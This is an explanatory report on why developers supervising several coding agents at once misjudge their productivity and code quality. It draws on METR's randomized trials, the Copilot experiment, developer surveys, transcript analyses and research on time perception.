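# Why People Supervising Several Coding Agents Misjudge Their Own Productivity and the Quality of the Output

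## What supervising several coding agents involves and what can be misjudged

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by itself. It reads and changes files, runs commands and reports back. These agents came into everyday use in 2025, and some developers soon began to run several at once. An early account, The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, describes software engineers starting a handful of agents on separate tasks and moving between them. The supervisor is the person who assigns the work, answers the agents' questions and accepts or rejects the results. Parallel agents are two or more agent sessions running at the same time under one supervisor.

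Throughout the day, supervisors judge how many hours this way of working saves, whether the extra output matters, whether another agent would help, whether any agent is stuck, and whether the code is sound. They can be wrong about any of these, in either direction. The perception gap is the difference between the change in speed or quality that a person reports and the change that was measured. Few studies have examined parallel agents directly, and much of the evidence therefore comes from people using a single AI tool or from older kinds of automation.

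### A working session with three agents

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop with access to tools. The developer types a task, and a program called the harness passes it to the model. The model's reply contains requests to use tools, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests. The harness carries these out, in some setups only after the developer approves them, and feeds the results back to the model for the next round. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete. It can run for minutes or hours, and the developer doesn't have to watch it.

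For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practised users of parallel agents at Microsoft Research and found that idle time while a single agent was busy consistently led them to start another. The paper also describes a fictional developer, Amelia, who has five tasks in two projects. A support portal needs a fix to the way it splits its ticket list into pages, an export function, and a better screen for when there is nothing to show. A separate data-import program needs to retry after a failed attempt, and needs tests for those retries. The researchers give Amelia a planning tool and a dashboard they built. Suppose instead that she has only ordinary terminal windows.

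She first has to split the work. She can't start an agent on each of the five tasks at once, because the page repair and the export change the same file, and the retry tests depend on how the retrying turns out. Three tasks can start now and two must wait. A mistake at this point can take a long time to fix. One of the interviewed developers let agents overlap in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history) and then spent longer reconciling their changes than the tasks would have taken one after another.

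Amelia then starts three sessions. A session is one run of an agent, with its own conversation history, and what she types in one does not reach the others. Each agent therefore needs its own instructions about which files matter, which approach to take, and what counts as done. Each also gets a separate working copy of the code, so that their edits cannot conflict before she combines them.

A few minutes later the retry agent stops to ask whether the program should abandon the whole import or skip the one record when every retry has failed. The answer depends on what the program's users need, which can't be determined from the code. But Amelia is reading the output of the page repair, so the retry agent waits. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed watched for finished work, questions, errors and unexpected delays, and they most consistently missed the questions and errors.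 Agents also ask for permission, and these requests deserve some care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the finished code.

After answering, Amelia goes back to the page repair and has to reconstruct what she asked for and what the agent has tried. One interviewee "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot", GitHub's coding assistant. Half of the group kept running notes in text files to avoid this problem.

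Meanwhile the agent working on the empty screen has finished. Agents often submit such work as a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes. In code review, a person reads the changes, perhaps runs the program, and either asks for corrections or approves the changes to be merged into the main code. Amelia merges the new screen, answers a second question from the retry agent, and reviews and merges the page repair before she can start the export. An interviewee who ran five or six sessions at a time said that the constant questions and redirections made the work feel like full-time coding again.

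### How common the practice is

Using coding agents has become common, but running several at once is still uncommon, at least outside the AI companies. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The published figures do not separate using one agent at a time from running several in parallel.

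The best numbers on how many people run several agents at once come from OpenAI, whose agent Codex records when sessions overlap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined one week in June. Roughly a third of Codex users outside the company ran two or more agents at the same time at some point that week, and most of those never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's own staff, who face no usage limits, about nine in ten ran at least two at once. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 69% reported a single-agent setup, 17% several specialised agents and 16% overlapping or coordinated ones. Both sources include people who are not software developers.

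### What the supervisor has to judge

At the end of the session Amelia might say that the agents saved her an afternoon. This is a claim about speed uplift, which is how many times longer the tasks done with AI would have taken without it. If the five tasks took two hours and would have taken six by hand, the uplift is three. Amelia cannot time the six hours because she never did the tasks by hand, and doing them now that she has seen the solutions would not be a fair comparison. She could time the two hours, but they are hard to divide among the tasks, since she worked on one while an agent worked on another. Some developers in a trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR also found it difficult to report how long a task had taken when they had spent the waiting time on something unrelated (METR, 2026).

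Even if six hours is right, Amelia was not necessarily three times as useful. Without agents, she might have repaired the ticket list and left the empty screen as it was, with little loss to anyone. Value uplift accounts for this by measuring how many times more useful a person's whole output is with AI than without it. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. It gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but does not matter much to the project. Time saved can also understate the gain in value, because AI can make feasible a valuable task that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Measuring Amelia's value uplift would require comparing what colleagues and users gained from her finished work with what they would have gained from the work she would have done without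 agents. The first gain emerges over months and is hard to separate from other people's contributions, and the second cannot be observed because that work was never done.

How many agents to run depends on fan-out, the number of agents or robots that one person can keep usefully busy. To measure hers, Amelia would have to work on comparable tasks for some weeks with two, three or four agents, choosing the number at random each day. She would then count the accepted work per hour of her own time and subtract later repairs. Hardly anyone will do this. She can see how busy she and the agents' windows are, but that doesn't measure output. Her memory of good days also misleads her. On a day when she ran four agents, the tasks were probably easy to divide, and she may credit the extra agent with results that were due to the tasks.

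Supervisors can also misjudge the state of the running work. Checking their judgment fully would require a record of every time an agent stalled, asked something or went off course, and of when the supervisor noticed. Session logs record much of what the agents did, but nobody records when the supervisor noticed. Supervisors can't remember problems they never noticed, so they judge how well they keep watch by the problems they caught. Among the 203 agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 58% rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding, yet only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

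The quality of the finished code becomes clear only later. Researchers can measure it by counting the faults that emerge in use, running independent tests, or seeding defects (placing known faults in test material) and checking how many a reviewer finds. Amelia has none of these measurements when she approves a pull request. A review that turns up nothing feels the same whether the code is clean or she has missed a fault, and 51% of the respondents in the same survey found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. A fault may surface weeks later and fall to a colleague who has no reason to connect it with that afternoon's work. The hours spent on the repair belong in the calculation of time saved, but they are almost never included.

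### Where the evidence comes from

A randomized trial provides the comparison that the supervisor lacks. In METR's design, developers list the tasks they intend to do, and each task is randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit AI use. Because the assignment ignores difficulty, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard on average, and a difference in completion time larger than chance would produce suggests that AI affected the time. But randomization balances only the tasks on the list. A developer who dreads doing a task without AI can leave it off, and METR learned from its participants that many were doing so.

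Because trials are small and programming tasks vary widely, researchers report an average with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance might have shifted the result. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. In an invented trial, tasks took 10% less time with agents, with an interval from 25% less to 5% more. That result is consistent with a considerable saving, no effect or a slight loss, so it does not show that the effect is zero. The interval also does not account for tasks that developers kept out of the random assignment.

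Self-reports are people's answers to questions in a survey or interview. They are cheap to collect and reach far more people than a trial can, and for some questions, such as how tiring it is to switch between sessions, there is almost no other source. They are weakest when the answer depends on something that did not happen, such as how long a task would have taken without AI. Measuring the perception gap requires both a person's estimate and a measurement of the same quantity. METR knows of only one study of AI and productivity that collected both, its own 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers. Survey results also depend on who responds and which responses are kept. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, and Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, hasty and otherwise suspect ones.

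An observational study of usage logs relies on what the software recorded while people worked, without assigning them to groups. Such studies can be enormous and do not depend on memory, but users sort themselves into the groups being compared. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from a firm that sells analytics to software companies, covers 30 days of use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users who ran four or more agents at their peak made a median of 2.3 commits (saved sets of code changes) per active hour, while those who never ran more than one made a median of zero. However, the first group had a median of 32.5 active hours in the month, and the second had 0.7. The comparison therefore does not show what a fourth agent would do for a regular user. The logs also could not show whether a person's parallel sessions belonged to one project or to several.

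Some researchers supplement such records with an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each pull request by 41 core contributors to Codex would have taken an experienced engineer working unassisted. It treats the result only as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. METR (2026) applied a similar method to the session transcripts of seven of its own staff and calls its figure a soft upper bound.

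### How checking fails

To judge running agents and finished code, a supervisor has to check them. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have named several ways this checking can fail.

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. For example, Amelia reads in the agent's summary of the page repair that all tests pass, and she approves the pull request without asking whether any test covers the last page of the list. She might also see no warning and assume that nothing is wrong.

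Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. After thirty clean runs, Amelia stops glancing at the retry window, and the agent spends forty minutes changing the wrong part of the program. She has failed to monitor the agent, but she has not accepted a bad result because she has not yet looked at one.

Vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. This time Amelia does watch the commands scrolling past in all three windows, but in the second hour she misses one that deletes a settings file, which she would have caught in the first ten minutes.

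These problems need different remedies. A break should help with the vigilance decrement but would do little about complacency, which comes from the agent's good record and is just as strong when the reviewer is rested. A timer that made Amelia open each window every ten minutes would counter complacency, but it would not cure automation bias, because she could still read a summary and rely on it instead of checking the code. If the only evidence is an approved pull request with a fault in it, it is hard to tell which of these problems led the reviewer to miss the fault. The reviewer may also have read every line carefully and not understood the code.

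## Estimating time saved: what randomized trials found

Nobody has yet run a randomized trial designed to measure how much time parallel agents save. In the most informative trial of AI coding tools, which METR ran in early 2025, developers mostly prompted an AI tool inside a code editor.

### METR's early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their project. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and most had high standards for new code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

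Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split large jobs so that most tasks would take two hours or less. They then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid generative AI, in most cases by a simulated coin flip. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 of the 246 completed tasks, and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. When they used AI, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

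The researchers fixed the tasks in advance because AI can inflate counts of output. A developer using AI may write wordier code or split one change into three pull requests, which raises the count even though the project gains nothing extra.

Developers logged only the time they spent actively working, which excluded time spent waiting for a reviewer, and they recorded work before and after review separately. Because these times were self-reported and the study was about faulty self-reports, Becker and colleagues compared them with the length of the developers' screen recordings. For the tasks that allowed this comparison, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the recordings.

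Programming tasks differ a great deal in length, and the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for that. They fitted this equation to the data:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining unexplained variation. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI were by chance slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the other tasks. After adjustment for the forecasts, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

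The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. That estimate differed from the measured effect by 39 percentage points. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they believed they needed about 80 minutes with it, while the measured effect implies about 119. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers'. The 34 economists METR asked expected an average saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists expected 38%.

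The developers' later estimate came from one question in an exit survey. They entered a single number for all their tasks, where 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 meant it had made them twice as slow. The measured slowdown comes from time logs the same developers kept, so they had known roughly how long each task took. They probably misjudged how long the AI tasks would have taken without AI, or had trouble summarizing weeks of mixed experience in one number.

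Still, the tasks they expected to take longer did tend to take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some sense of which tasks AI would suit better, although they overestimated the savings throughout. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the largest savings, a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

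### What the screen recordings showed

Becker and colleagues had people label what developers were doing in the recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. After the researchers discarded broken and doubtful recordings, 74 remained, covering 84 hours. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reading its output and being idle. None of the new activities took up a very large share. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took about 4%. The labellers began with the shorter recordings, so the shares may differ on longer tasks. Developers may have overlooked the lost time partly because it was spread across many small activities, but the study did not test this.

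The researchers then examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' expertise, which left AI little to add, and the size and complexity of the projects, where developers said AI performed worse. AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay for compatibility with older versions. It was unreliable too, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes Cursor generated. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a task with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand.

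The remaining cause was over-optimism. Developers were free to stop using the AI at any time. If they had noticed that it was slowing them down and stopped, the slowdown should have been close to zero. They kept using it, so their misjudgement probably contributed to the slowdown.

The evidence for ten other causes was mixed or missing. For instance, developers may have done more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, but the difference could be due to chance, and longer code is not necessarily more useful. They may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. People who finish a task less tired might well think it went faster.

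Becker and colleagues found evidence against six further causes. Cheating was rare, with labellers seeing AI in use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed. Developers who used similar editors for tasks with and without AI were still slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain the result. The researchers caution that all these comparisons rely on small subgroups and are only suggestive.

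### The Copilot experiment, where developers guessed too low

Three years earlier, developers in a different experiment had made the opposite mistake. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, when it suggested lines and whole functions as a programmer worked. They hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those who finished sooner earned more. The researchers timed each participant from receiving the starting files until the code first passed all 12 automatic tests. Among those who finished, the Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

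The Copilot users underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% on average. Peng and colleagues call this a 35% increase in productivity and compare it directly with the measured 55.8% reduction in completion time, although the two figures may not be in the same unit. If the participants meant that they had worked 35% faster, they were claiming only 26% less time, which would make the underestimate larger.

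These estimates deserve less weight than those in METR's trial. Each participant did the task only once, with or without Copilot, so their estimates can't be compared with their own times under both conditions. The control group, which had only watched a one-minute demonstration video, also estimated the likely gain at 35%, so the users' estimate may not have depended much on what happened while they worked.

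Across the two studies, each group's average estimate of the time saved was between 20% and 39%, while the measured effects ranged from 56% less time to 19% more. People may have a general idea that AI saves about a quarter or a third of the time, and adjust it too little for the specific task. This would explain why developers guessed too low in one study and too high in the other, but two studies are not enough to establish it.

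Slowdowns were not typical of earlier trials either. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that developers in a company were about 21% faster with AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) attributes the contrast between the Copilot and METR results to task complexity, since the Copilot trial used a short exercise that needed no background and the METR trial used real changes to large projects. This is plausible, but the two trials also differed in the tool, the participants' experience and how the researchers paid them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of complexity.

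### Objections to the 2025 trial

The trial included only sixteen developers. The confidence interval for the slowdown begins at just 2%, and it widened somewhat when the researchers recalculated it to allow for chance in which developers took part. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that AI slowed these developers at all. The evidence that they overestimated its help is much stronger, because the 20% saving they believed in lies far outside the interval. The small sample still leaves the size of this gap among developers in general uncertain. Hourly pay is a smaller concern because, although it might tempt people to work slowly, it would do so with and without AI.

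A more serious problem is the age of the tools. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) stresses that the agent in the trial had limited capabilities and that developers used it interactively instead of leaving it to work alone. The 19% figure therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of current agents. The finding about self-assessment depends less on the tools' age. Developers believed the tool had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and a better model doesn't make it easier to know how long a task would have taken without it.

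Lack of practice does not appear to be the main cause of the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used tools like ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown for developers with and without earlier Cursor experience, and it stayed about the same when the researchers left out each developer's first eight AI tasks. The outside experts knew how many of the developers had used such tools and still predicted large savings.

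Only two developers reported more than 50 hours of Cursor use, too few to show whether hundreds of hours of practice make a difference. The original analysis counted only one of them, who was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, the second told the researchers that he or she had misreported and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. That developer was slower with AI, and including both reduces the group's estimated benefit to about zero.

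Becker and colleagues largely accept the objection about mature codebases. They list the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them among the likely causes of the slowdown, and they think a substantial speedup is possible on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. One participant who was new to a particular tool thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. So the slowdown applied to experts working in code they knew well. It is unknown whether developers elsewhere misjudge their speed by as much, and the Copilot experiment suggests they may even underestimate it.

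METR (2025) considered whether to report that AI had slowed these developers or to emphasise only the gap between the effect they expected and the actual effect. The evidence for the gap has held up better than the evidence for the slowdown.

### The late-2025 trial and its missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or younger projects. They supplied more than 800 tasks. The design was much the same, but METR cut developers' pay to $50 an hour.

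With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. The returning developers' estimated speedup contrasts with the slowdown of early 2025, but those who chose to return may not be typical of the original 16.

METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of selection effects in which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

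In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and half the time on the other two, so all ten take 17.2 hours instead of 20, a saving of 14%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI, the measured saving is 5%.

Also, more developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. They are probably the ones who rely on AI most. METR thinks the lower pay put some off too, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a developer believes AI helps.

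Other developers joined but were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were unexpectedly hard, the remaining ones would make unaided work look faster than it is, which would also make AI's advantage seem smaller. METR considers these unfinished tasks a lesser problem than developers refusing to join or withholding tasks.

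This argument assumes that developers can predict where AI will help, because they held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. In the first trial, developers were wrong about the overall size of the effect but fairly good at telling which tasks AI suited. If the same is true here, the missing tasks did have larger savings than the submitted ones, though perhaps not as large as the developers thought.

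An outside analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, points in the same direction. It estimates a speedup of 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. To see how much selection might matter, TFD supposed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the sample. That gives a speedup of about 20%. The result is only an illustration, because TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold and other values to favour large speedups. This kind of calculation also can't show what happened on tasks that nobody submitted.

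How much time AI saves on those tasks therefore remains unknown, and how strongly participants refused to work without it is a poor guide. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which may be about comfort as much as speed.

### Whether developers' estimates have become accurate

Developers are probably faster with AI now than without it, unlike during the slowdown of early 2025. METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and agents have improved considerably since then. But developers may still misjudge how much time they save. A developer who works 30% faster with agents but believes the work goes three times as fast will make bad plans, despite being right that agents help.

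METR warns that the very high speedups some participants reported may be unreliable, and the forecasts in the late-2025 data also give some reason for doubt. On tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour, TFD's estimate is a saving of roughly 12%. A 12% saving comes to an hour only if the task takes more than eight hours, so unless most of these tasks were that long, the developers had again expected too much. This is a rough inference, partly because some developers had trouble timing tasks that overlapped.

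No later trial seems to have compared developers' own estimates of time saved with measured times for the same people. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) had students program both with and without AI, but they compared the students' workload ratings with their performance scores, not estimated times with measured times. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on AI coding assistants by Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), found that results based on people's opinions were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results were more often neutral or negative. This is consistent with people overestimating the benefit, but the two kinds of result often come from different studies with different participants.

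The closest recent test is one of the three studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Some members of the public predicted how long short everyday tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist, would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks. The predicted saving averaged 55.7 seconds, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from chance. People predicted the unaided time well, at 99 seconds against an actual 94, but they predicted 43 seconds with AI when the tasks took 86. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, longer than the time they had predicted for the whole task.

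Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In another of the studies, Yu and colleagues had participants do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were more inclined to believe that it was faster. A minute of arithmetic is very different from a programming task, and a developer who works with agents every day gets far more feedback than these participants. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that practice alone will make estimates accurate.

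In one medical study, AI did seem to save time, but people still could not tell how much. Lobentanzer describes the study, which covered 252 physicians who used AI tools that draft notes from conversations with patients. Heavier use was associated with slightly less time spent on documentation, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each ten-percentage-point increase in use. Most of the physicians (86.5%) believed that their documentation time had fallen, but those who believed this were no more likely than the others to show a measured reduction.

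## Counting time when several agents run at once

Few people time themselves, and their sense of how long something took is unreliable. Supervisors should still find it easier to determine how long work took with agents than how long it would have taken without them, since they were there for it. But when several agents run at once, even someone with a stopwatch has to decide which minutes to count toward which task.

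### Effort and waiting

Work that feels easy may seem quicker than it was. In a second set of experiments, reported in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 836 US adults do short everyday tasks alone or with a chatbot while a hidden timer ran. The chatbot lowered the effort people reported by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Reported effort fell by a statistically significant amount on 15 of the 24 tasks, but completion time did so on only three. Participants who pasted the instructions into the chatbot reported slightly less effort than those who wrote their own prompts, but finished no sooner.

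Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake a saving in effort for a saving in time. They did not test this, and the time estimates in their study were predictions, made largely by people who had not done the tasks, so the study does not show that people misremember how long a task took because it felt easy. The errors in *The efficiency-gain illusion* don't fit the explanation neatly either. People misjudged the time only for tasks done with AI, and the effort only for tasks done alone, which they expected to be harder than they were. If people simply inferred time from effort, the two errors should occur together.

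For programmers, this explanation is still a conjecture, because Becker and colleagues could not tell whether their developers were trading speed for ease.

People may also forget the time they spend waiting, but that can't explain much of the error in these studies. The chatbot took about three seconds to reply, and the developers in METR's first trial spent only 4% of their time waiting. Reading the output can take far longer. On one logic problem, people expected to finish more than two minutes faster with the chatbot, but they took almost two minutes longer because its answers were long and hard to follow.

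Coding agents can run for much longer than a chatbot takes to reply, and supervisors often fill the wait with another task. METR considers the time measurements from its second trial unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. This evidence comes directly from programmers, but it doesn't show whether they report too much time or too little. Nobody appears to have tested whether supervisors forget the waits.

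### Mental load and interruptions

Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *How cognitive load affects duration judgments*, combined 117 experiments on how a demanding task changes a person's sense of time. They divided the duration people reported by the actual duration, so a ratio of 0.8 means ten minutes seemed like eight.

How mental load affects judged time depends on whether people know in advance that they will have to judge it. If they do, load makes the period seem shorter. The effect is moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations, and the average ratio of judged to actual time was 0.90 for easy tasks and 0.78 for difficult ones. The usual explanation is that keeping track of time takes attention, and a hard task leaves less of it. If the question comes as a surprise afterwards, load makes the period seem longer, probably because people judge the duration by how much they remember changing.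 This effect is smaller and less certain, at 0.26 standard deviations overall. It was very large, at 1.29, in the few experiments where interruptions or other striking events broke up the period, and close to zero in the rest.

A supervisor's afternoon is demanding and full of interruptions. A busy stretch with three agents may seem short to Amelia, the developer in the earlier example, if she plans to record her hours, but long if a colleague unexpectedly asks about it that evening.

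This is an inference from laboratory tasks, most of them very short. Block and colleagues classed anything of 60 seconds or more as long. When people knew they would be asked for a time estimate but answered after a delay of up to several minutes, load no longer made a detectable difference. The findings for longer periods conflict. *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations* (Tobin, Bisson and Grondin, 2010) found that video-game players gave estimates 23% higher on average when they knew in advance that they would be asked. But *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* (Hart, Warren and Edwards, 2025) cites another experiment in which advance notice made a difference at 8 minutes and not at longer durations. So the research gives good reason to distrust a supervisor's sense of time, but it can't be used to correct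 the supervisor's estimates.

### How well programmers remember their hours

Hart and colleagues tested programmers directly, though the participants were beginners who did not use coding agents. They recorded the keystrokes of 33 students in an introductory course and compared the logs with the hours the students reported after each assignment. Across 105 submissions, students reported a median of 1.45 hours for every hour they had worked, and 78% of the reports were too high. Only 9.5% fell within the range the researchers counted as accurate. At the start of the course, 79% of the students had agreed that they could remember how long they worked on an assignment, but the confident students were no more accurate than the others.

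A pause in typing may mean that a student was thinking or had gone to lunch, so the researchers also calculated a minimum and maximum working time from each log. The minimum included only pauses of up to 45 seconds, and the maximum included pauses of up to two hours. About half of the reported times still fell outside that range. The logs missed anything a student did before the first keystroke, such as reading the assignment, but this is unlikely to explain errors of several hours.

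The study also partly tested whether interruptions lengthen remembered time. Students with a larger share of long pauses overestimated slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

An experienced developer may do better than these students, but a similar error could distort an estimate of time saved that is made from memory. If Amelia overestimates all her past work by the same proportion, the ratio of her time without agents to her time with them stays correct. But if she times her agents with a clock and remembers her work by hand as having taken 45% longer than it did, the uplift she calculates will also be 45% too high.

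### A worked example with three tasks

Suppose Amelia gives one task to each of three agents. The tasks would have taken her 90 minutes each by hand, or 270 minutes in all. She types for 20 minutes on each task. Running the agents takes two hours of her time, including the typing, and she then spends another hour reviewing and repairing their code. Her speed uplift depends on which of these minutes she counts.

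| What Amelia counts | Time with agents | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Typing only | 60 minutes | 4.5x |
| The two occupied hours, once | 120 minutes | 2.25x |
| The occupied hours plus review and repair | 180 minutes | 1.5x |
| Two full hours for each task | 360 minutes | 0.75x |

She might estimate an uplift of 4.5x if she remembers only the time when she was visibly doing something, and forgets the hour she spent reading output, waiting and working out where each agent had got to. Counting the whole occupied period once gives 2.25x, but the code is not yet ready to merge. Including review and repair brings the uplift down to 1.5x. This last figure measures how much of her working time the agents saved, provided that the 90 minutes for each task also include checking her own code.

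The apparent slowdown comes from timing each session separately. All three sessions run during the same two hours, so Amelia counts every minute three times. A study that recorded only each task's start and finish times would make the same mistake and report a slowdown for someone who had saved a third of her time.

The total also depends on what she did during the waits. If she spent 30 of the 120 minutes answering unrelated email that she had to answer anyway, that half-hour should be subtracted. Her time then falls to 150 minutes, and the uplift rises to 1.8x. If she spent the half-hour reading the news because there was no point in starting anything else, it should stay in the total.

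### METR's analysis of its own transcripts

METR tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven members of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It measured the time they spent by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message to an agent. Each window counted once, even if the person was active in several sessions, so overlapping sessions did not inflate the total.

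METR had one language model shorten the transcripts and a second, GPT-5, estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. METR told GPT-5 not to count time for failed or abandoned work or for setting up agents. The time savings factor is this estimate divided by the time spent.

The factors ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. The person with the highest average factor, 11.6x, ran a mean of 2.3 main agents at once, not counting the helpers those agents started. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents and had factors between 2.1x and 6.3x. Running more agents at once went with a higher factor, but this doesn't show that the extra agents caused it. The person with the highest factor also worked with Claude Code for 11.3 hours on a typical active day, while nobody else exceeded about four hours. This person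 wrote detailed plans before starting, which sometimes let agents run alone for hours, and may have had more tasks suited to that approach.

METR also points out that its trials may understate the gains from running agents in parallel, because they had developers complete tasks one at a time.

The way METR measured time probably raised some of the factors. A single message makes a full ten minutes count, which overstates short visits. But half an hour of reading finished code adds nothing unless the person also messages an agent during that time. In one session, a user sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that the work would take 785 minutes by hand, giving a factor of 196x, which implies about four minutes of the user's time. Most people would need longer than that to study an evaluation of 23 tools. In Amelia's case, this method could miss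 most of the hour of review, which would put the result closer to 2.25x than to 1.5x.

METR calls the factors soft upper bounds on the real gain, partly because people use agents for some low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The staff also specialise in their work, so they would have finished it by hand sooner than the hypothetical engineer in the judge's prompt. The judge tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining, and it could not detect when a later session undid the work of an earlier one.

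The factors also exclude work done without Claude Code. In METR's example, someone who codes with it for four hours at 4x and spends four hours in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5x. The upper bound is soft because a person could gain more from AI on work outside these transcripts, although METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

### Why the staff's lower estimates are hard to interpret

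METR also asked several of the staff, at the end of the day or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All their estimates were lower than the factors calculated with the judge, and most were below the 90% confidence interval. This seems to be the opposite of the result of the first METR trial, in which developers overestimated how much time they saved.

This does not show that the staff underestimated, because the judge's figure for the time saved is only an estimate. METR had checked the judge against 34 staff estimates. The judge's estimate was longer in most cases, and on average the two were within a factor of two to three of each other. The staff's figures were not timings of work done by hand either, so even close agreement would not have proved the judge right.

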